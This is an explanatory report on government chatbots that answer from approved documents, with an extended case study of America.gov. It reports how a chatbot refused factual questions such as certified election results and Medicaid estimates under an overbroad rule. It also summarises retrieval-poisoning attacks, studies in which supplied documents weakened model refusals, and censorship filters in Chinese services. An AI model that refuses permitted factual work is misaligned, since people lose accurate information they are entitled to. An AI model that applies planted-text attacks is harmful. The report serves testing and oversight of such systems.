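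Refusals differ in how much they tell the user. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that explains whether a subject is missing from the collection altogether or is present without the requested detail. A citizen who reads "The bulletin gives the overall rate but no figure for people under 25" learns what the state has and hasn't published. "I can't help with that" could mean a gap in the collection, a failed search or a refusal rule. A government that doesn't want to draw attention to the missing figure has a reason to prefer the vague reply.

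If the operator logs refusals, it can also see which questions the chatbot didn't answer. A passport office can use the log to decide which pages to write next. A government that has deliberately withheld a figure can see how many people are asking for it, and possibly who they are.

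## How answers escape the approved documents

A chatbot can give an unapproved answer even when the right passage is in the collection and easy to find. The earlier formula, p(y | q, R(q, D)), leaves out two things that a real prompt often contains: the earlier conversation, h, and any text the user has pasted in, u. With these added, it becomes

p(y | q, h, u, R(q, D))

The operator approves only D, which leaves several ways for other material to shape the answer:

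| Route | What changes in the formula |
| --- | --- |
| The router doesn't search | R(q, D) drops out |
| The conversation gets long | h grows, while R(q, D) stays about the same size |
| The user pastes in a document | u may contradict R(q, D) |
| Someone uses the same model elsewhere | D and the operator's instructions are missing |
| An outsider plants a text | D contains something the operator never approved |

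All five routes work because retrieval changes the model's input but not the parameters it learned in training. A model that learned that unemployment was 8% can still produce that figure whenever the input doesn't steer it to the bulletin's 3%.

### When the router doesn't search

A router can reasonably skip the search when someone types "good morning". Translation and creative writing often involve facts, but the router may skip the search for them too, because the user either supplies the text or wants something invented. If a pupil asks for a speech about jobs for a school debate, the router may classify the request as creative writing, and the speech may then give the 8% figure. This matters for Xinhua Yudian because drafting articles is one of its main functions.

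Skipping a necessary search does more harm than running an unnecessary one. *ORDER* (2026) tested a router that chooses which historical collections to search. Of 287 questions that needed a collection called *Les Débats*, the router sent two to the newspapers alone, and no later step could recover the missing documents. It searched unnecessarily on three of 151 questions, which only added irrelevant documents. Two in 287 is a low error rate, but a service that received 100,000 such questions a day would fail to search the right collection about 700 times.

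Routers may also do worse in real use than in tests. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a production system in which routers predicted which questions needed extra processing by a language model. All of them fell well short of the best possible choices, and they did even worse on questions from real users. Fanar-Sadiq's first classifier made a similar kind of error, missing about one Islamic question in thirteen.

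Some routers skip the search when the model seems to know the answer. *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG* (2026) lists methods that judge this from the model's word probabilities or its internal activations. *R³AG* (2026) explains that retrieved passages can mislead a model that would have answered correctly from memory. Skipping the search therefore makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but it defeats the purpose of an approved collection. These routers are less likely to retrieve the bulletin when the model is more certain of the 8% figure.

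*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) reports how often five Chinese chatbots run searches, which cover the web rather than a closed collection. In March 2025, with search enabled, the researchers asked each chatbot 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. The table leaves out questions that the services blocked as soon as they received them.

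| Service | Completed a search | Not blocked after a search | Not blocked without a completed search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 98% | 94.7% | 80% |
| Baidu-Chat | 89% | 65% | 2.2% |
| Kimi | 81% | 67% | 90.9% |
| Doubao | 60% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 22.4% | 88.3% |

DeepSeek seldom searched, and when it did, its filters usually blocked the answer. Searching may have brought in text that set off the filters, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly for the most sensitive questions. Ablove and colleagues didn't repeat the questions with search turned off, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

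### Long conversations and users' documents

Retrieved passages make up a smaller share of the prompt as a conversation gets longer. Five 300-word passages total 1,500 words, less than a tenth of the prompt once the conversation reaches 15,000 words. Length probably matters less than content. Models follow a document less often once they have given their own answer, and they favour text that appears more than once. Both effects can occur in a long conversation about unemployment if the 8% figure keeps coming up. But the experiments that found these effects used short prompts, so they don't show how strong the effects would be after an hour of chat.

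A citizen can also paste in a foreign newspaper article that reports 8% and ask whether the figure is right. The operator may have kept that article out of the collection, but now it is in the prompt next to the bulletin. Because the article supports what the model learned, the model is more likely to keep the answer it learned.

Banning pasted text would solve this, but it would make some chatbots useless for their main task. Xinhua Yudian, for example, can check quotations only if officials give it their drafts. An operator could instead label the user's text as material to check and the retrieved passages as the source for the answer. An instruction to "use only the documents" doesn't make this distinction, because a pasted article is a document too.

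### When documents weaken a refusal

Operators may also rely on the base model to refuse certain questions, as its developer trained it to do. Adding documents can make the model less likely to refuse, even if the documents are harmless.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. The questions covered 16 kinds of risk, including malware, misinformation and political campaigning. For each question, they used a keyword search to pick five paragraphs from English Wikipedia and instructed the model to use only these. They then used a safety classifier to label the answers safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

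| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with harmful content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Only 5.3% of the searches returned harmful content, and most of the unsafe answers came after harmless paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, the overall share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and 82% of those answers followed harmless paragraphs. Gemma seemed to resist the effect, but partly because it failed to find information. It also refused 22.2% of innocent questions whose answers were in the paragraphs.

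An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave after receiving harmless documents. In some, the model had repurposed a document, for example by turning a text about how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding the police. In others, it had added its own knowledge despite the instruction to answer from the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without documents, so requests to answer from sources fall outside it.

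In a smaller test from the same study, more directly relevant to approved collections, the researchers asked models 445 harmless questions and supplied random, irrelevant paragraphs. A model that used only these paragraphs should have answered none correctly. Phi-3 Medium got 28.8% right and Llama 2 70B 21.1%, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 8B got only 0.3% right, but it sometimes drew on memory when answering harmful questions.

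Later work only partly confirms that harmless documents make models less safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open models 346 harmful questions and chose the documents themselves, so search quality couldn't affect the results. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information. Related documents without that information clearly raised the rate of unsafe answers only for Qwen 2.5 7B. Random documents produced the safest answers, which suggests that extra text alone isn't the cause.

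In one case, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents. When it had documents related to the question, it wrote that they didn't contain the information, then answered anyway. But such answers weren't necessarily correct. With related documents, the share of Qwen's answers that contained the expected harmful information rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%.

Both studies tested dangerous requests, so their rates don't apply to political questions, though the same problem might occur there. Claude Opus 4 also stopped refusing to take sides once it had arguments to read. An operator that depends on a model's refusals should therefore test whether the model still refuses when the prompt contains passages.

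### The same model without the collection

The model behind a government chatbot usually has other users. Anyone with access to Anthropic's own services can ask Claude a question without GOV.UK Chat's documents or instructions. Other software can use such models through an application programming interface (API). If the developer has published the weights, people can also run the model on their own computers.

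The closest evidence comes from Chinese models, whose official services add political filters. DeepSeek's service, for example, sometimes deletes an answer it has begun, as it did when the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Qwen had often sent nearly the whole answer to the user's computer before blocking it. In such cases, the service is withholding an answer that the model can produce.

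Such blocks can depend on how people reach the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested models with questions about companies' annual reports and found that filters in Chinese models blocked some legitimate questions, depending on the access route as much as on the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that the API of the Chinese company Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China for its model Kimi K3, separately from the model's own refusals.

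Other restrictions are in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model itself with 10,030 prompts that triggered political censorship. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, refused only 12.92% of the same prompts. Even in R1, the learned content hasn't disappeared. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive terms than the answer.

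*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) distinguishes filters in a provider's service, which affect only that service, from restrictions in the weights, which go wherever the model is copied. It can be hard to tell which kind is affecting a given model's answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 differed from a group of mostly Western models on 100 China-sensitive questions, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. That is surprising if the restrictions are in the weights, unless Amazon's version used different settings or a modified model. However, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found in informal checks that DeepSeek's website and API behaved alike.

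None of these comparisons also tests the model with search on and off. To separate the effect of search from differences between the app, the API and a local copy, a tester would have to ask all three the same questions, each with and without the same retrieved pages.

### Planted text

Outsiders can also try to get their own text into the collection. This is hard to do without an insider or a hacked website if officials wrote every page. But many official sites also publish text written by others, such as comments on a proposed law or submissions to an inquiry. A product that searches the web, as Xinhua Yudian does for its briefings, is more exposed. *RevPRAG* (2024) notes that a small amount of malicious text on a website can be enough if the system retrieves it.

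In an early test of this risk, *PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five false texts for each targeted question to a collection of millions and produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. A large collection gives little protection because the model reads only the few passages that best match the question, so a planted text competes only with the other top results. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses only one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

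The attacker in these experiments could add text freely and knew which questions to target. The operator's main defence is therefore to control who can add documents, and leaving public comments out of the index is an easy first step. *RevPRAG* proposes a further check for signs of planted text in the model's activations, but this requires access to the model's internals. Citizens are unlikely to notice a false answer, since it would link to the official site like any other.

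### Filters and retraining

Operators don't have to rely on retrieval alone. All five services that Ablove and colleagues tested block both questions and answers, and three can also block after a search. A filter on answers works even if the router skipped the search, but it isn't very consistent. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked in all five attempts. Blocks on the questions themselves were much more consistent.

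Retraining goes further because it changes the model's weights. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news examples scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original called it an autocracy.

Such training can be hard to undo. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have altered R1's weights so that it answers sensitive questions without refusing. But a model that no longer refuses can still give the official view. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found official Chinese framing in at least some answers from every company's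 models. They also found that it persisted in "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek.

Retraining suits a fixed doctrine better than a monthly statistic, because the model would need new training whenever the statistic changed. Retraining also can't change copies that other people already have. In the unemployment example, anyone could still download the original model and get 8% as the answer.

### Ordinary use

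Most people probably use whatever service they are given. Ablove and colleagues cite a figure of more than 600 million users of China's government-approved language model services in 2024. Running a large model at home takes equipment and skill that few of them are likely to have. But the figure doesn't show how many also use an unapproved service. People who use only the official chatbot can also still be affected by a router error or a long conversation.

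Most of the evidence comes from questions that researchers chose to provoke a failure, so the failure rates don't apply to everyday use. Two studies used more ordinary material. In Spörer's test of questions about annual reports, filters in Chinese models caused refusals in 0.08% of attempts. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) used 1,024 randomly chosen opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, three of which triggered filters at Chinese providers. Those three described a class of Taiwanese warships, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist, though the paragraph about the activist also contained a sexual phrase that may have set off the filter.

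These rates are low, but they measure how often a provider's filter interferes, which could happen with an approved document as easily as with any other text. They don't measure how often an ordinary user gets an unapproved answer. An operator could estimate that from its own logs by randomly sampling conversations in which the router skipped the search, running the search afterwards, and counting the answers that contradict the results.

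## When the official record contradicts the government: America.gov

Even answers drawn from approved documents can cause trouble for a chatbot's operator. President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a chatbot that answers "only from official government sources". On the first day, its answers contradicted him on several subjects, including the 2020 election, which he lost but claims to have won. It then began refusing to answer some of the same questions.

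### The site and its promises

America.gov searches about 29,000 government websites, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). The National Design Studio, a White House team, built it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, runs it. It uses two commercial models, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Engadget reports that Google confirmed it is "a technology partner" and that Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, disclosed the use of Grok.

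Trump's executive order covers online federal services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and some military and intelligence services. For now the chatbot only answers questions. According to the site, applications and renewals will be available by early 2027, though ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) lists Medicare enrolment and passport renewal as expected later in 2026.

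The order leaves each agency in control of its own records, as National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains. The chatbot therefore relies on pages that its team didn't write, many of them from earlier presidencies.

*Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) also reports that the White House told Americans in a press release that they could ask "any question", but that the site ruled out "campaign or party information".

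### First answers and later ones

TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that when Variety asked who won the 2020 election, the chatbot named Joe Biden and cited the National Archives, which records the electoral votes. It also answered that Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration drew a bigger crowd than Trump's in 2017. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that the chatbot also contradicted the president on climate change and term limits.

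The chatbot began refusing to answer questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to an Associated Press report cited by TheWrap. Scribner's article, published at 12:46 p.m. Washington time that day, already mentions the refusals. The chatbot also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of a felony, although both are in the official record.

The table combines results from TheWrap, AFP (a news agency whose report The Straits Times carried), Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026), and The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*. The New Republic drew on posts on X, some by the CNN reporter Daniel Dale. The law in the fifth and sixth rows is the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 tax and spending law.

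| Question | First answer | Later answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who won the 2020 election? | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 (National Archives) | Refused on 29 September; refused for some users and answered for others on 30 September |
| Was there widespread fraud in that election? | Official findings showed none that changed the result | Refused |
| What happened on 6 January 2021? | People broke into the Capitol | Refused on the morning of 30 September, answered that afternoon |
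| Was inflation under Biden the worst in history? | No | Refused, according to Dale; "No", with official price data, according to AFP |
| How many people will lose Medicaid and other social services because of the law? | 10.4 million will lose health insurance by 2034 (Congressional Budget Office) | Refused |
| Did the law on average make the poorest poorer and the richest richer? | "Yes" | Refused |
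| How many children will die because of cuts to USAID, the foreign aid agency? | 4.5 million under the age of five by 2030 (a study) | Refused |

The two reports on inflation for 30 September can both be right, since the reporters may have asked at different times or worded their questions differently. AFP's answer cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, which contradicts Trump. Prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, but more than 14% in the year to March 1980.

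Results varied within a single newsroom too. At about 9:15 that morning, Lotz asked who had won in 2020 and got a refusal, as did an editor in New Jersey. A colleague in Arkansas got Biden's name and the vote count. Another in Florida got different results when asking who won and when asking what federal sources say about who won. Asking what sources say didn't reliably avoid a refusal, since Lotz got one when she asked what official documents say about 6 January. By the time her article appeared, shortly before 5 p.m., she was getting the launch-day answers again.

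### Why official sources contradicted the president

The first answers are mostly what a grounded chatbot should give. America.gov's collection includes work by people who don't answer to the president, or whose job is to publish whatever they find. The Congressional Budget Office works for Congress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics belongs to the executive branch, but its economists calculate inflation by an established method whoever is in power. If the president disputes either agency's figures, a chatbot can't conform to both the state's records and its leader's claims. Xinhua Yudian is less likely to face this conflict, because the Party controls what enters its collection.

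Official sources can keep using an old name after the government changes it. According to Stan, the chatbot's description of the Pentagon still used the name "Department of Defense", although Trump has changed it to "Department of War". On launch day he also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but according to National Law Review they don't have to revise older documents, so a search could return both terms for years.

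The election answer is weak evidence that the documents determined what the chatbot wrote. Gemini and Grok must both have learned in training that Biden won, so either would probably have named him without a search. The Medicaid figure is somewhat better evidence, since a model is less likely to reproduce one particular estimate correctly from training. It is harder to tell whether the USAID figure came from the documents, because The New Republic describes its source only as a study, which an official page may have quoted or which may have been in the model's training data.

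The answers also differed in how clearly they attributed their claims. On election fraud, the chatbot referred to "official federal assessments", so a reader could tell whose finding it was. On the effects of the tax law, it replied only "Yes" because the user had asked for one word, so a disputed judgment about the president's main law appeared as the government website's own view.

### A rule about subjects

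Several of the later replies open with "I do not provide political commentary" and then name what the user asked about, such as "analysis of past elections" or "assessments of how legislation affected income groups". None of the later replies disputes a source. The varied endings suggest that the models wrote the refusals themselves, following a refusal rule in the system prompt, because a filter outside the model would usually return one stock message.

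Such an instruction can easily cover too much. A count of electoral votes isn't commentary, and Medicaid is one of the programmes the site exists to explain. When asked about USAID, the chatbot declined to estimate "deaths from legislation", although the user had asked about funding cuts.

A refusal rule would also have been the easiest way to stop the election answer. If the GSA had instead removed every page that names Biden as the winner, the search would have returned nothing useful, and the models would have fallen back on what they learned in training, which is also that Biden won. Adding a page claiming that Trump won might not have worked either. Models often follow a single false document, but this one would have competed in the search with many official pages that name Biden, and models tend to favour whatever the prompt repeats.

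RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Administration's AI Chatbot Reportedly 'No Longer Debunks' 2020 Election Fraud* (2026) describes the chatbot as appearing to back up Trump's claim, but in the replies the article reports, the chatbot only declines to answer. Blocking the subject doesn't give users a false answer, though they may not realize that the National Archives has accurate information on it.

### Other explanations

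David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. If a question is on the edge of what a model treats as political, whether the model answers may depend on chance. Gemini and Grok may also treat such questions differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

Chance could explain why colleagues got different replies on the same day, but it is a poor explanation for the change between the two days. The New Republic lists five questions that the chatbot first answered and later refused. If the probability of a refusal had been 1/2 throughout, and the replies were independent, the probability of five answers followed by five refusals would be

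(1/2)⁵ · (1/2)⁵ = 1/1,024

Any other constant probability would make this sequence less likely. But the examples aren't a random sample. People on X were more likely to share a striking answer than a refusal, and the magazine was looking for answers that had changed. If we count only the five refusals, the probability is 1 in 32, and it would be higher if the magazine left out questions that the chatbot still answered. A better test would be to ask the same question a hundred times a day in new sessions and compare the daily refusal rates.

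If the site stores replies for no more than two hours, a reply given at 9:15 a.m. on 30 September can't have been generated before 7:15. The chatbot must therefore have generated both answers and refusals that day, rather than repeating some from the day before. This might be because the two models differ, or because a new instruction had reached only some of the site's servers.

The operator may also have planned the limit before launch. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the site already described itself as politically neutral on the first day. Perhaps the developers noticed that their ban on campaign and party information wasn't working and repaired it. But the refusals went well beyond that ban, since neither a certified election result nor a Medicaid estimate is campaign information. A repair would also be a change of settings after launch, so it would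 differ from a political intervention mainly in motive.

A change to the index fits the evidence least well. If the relevant pages had disappeared, the chatbot should have replied that it had found no source, or answered from memory. Instead, it cited the subject as its reason for declining. A tester could check this more directly by uploading the National Archives' page as a PDF and asking who won according to it. If the chatbot still refused, missing documents couldn't explain the refusal.

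### The Minecraft poem

If a user types "play Minecraft", the chatbot recites a bureaucratic version of the poem that ends the video game, in which the player becomes a "constituent". TechCrunch reported that this was not a glitch, and Stan calls it an Easter egg, a hidden joke that developers add on purpose, though it could be mistaken for a model repeating text from its training. The developers can evidently attach a special response to a particular request, and they made at least one exception to the promise about official sources. That doesn't show that they did the same for questions about the election.

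### Who changed what

Some headlines went further than the evidence. The New Republic's headline says Trump reprogrammed the chatbot, and the headline on Weissert's story says the White House made it stop answering. The New Republic's article says only that someone at the GSA appears to have adjusted it, an inference from the changed replies. AFP considered it unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. RadarOnline, a tabloid, reports that some testers encountered an outage just before the refusals appeared. An update could have caused the outage, but so could heavy traffic after the launch.

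The White House told Axios that it would keep updating America.gov "to provide Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", without confirming or denying a change to the political answers. According to RadarOnline, the White House also said that the president and his team had been clear about 2020. The GSA didn't immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot refused to share its instructions. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the changes could be a matter of probability, but that the guardrails could also be fitting the answers to what the president or his party wants.

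At a Google event in October, GSA administrator Ed Forst called the site his "moonshot." Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, talked at the same event about helping more than 100 million people, according to FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*. Neither addressed the refusals in the remarks the article quotes.

The GSA could clear up much of this by publishing dated versions of the system prompt. It might object, as the British team behind GOV.UK Chat did, that a published prompt helps people who want to make the chatbot misbehave. A dated list of blocked subjects would reveal much less, and it would let citizens tell a gap in the records from a decision not to answer.
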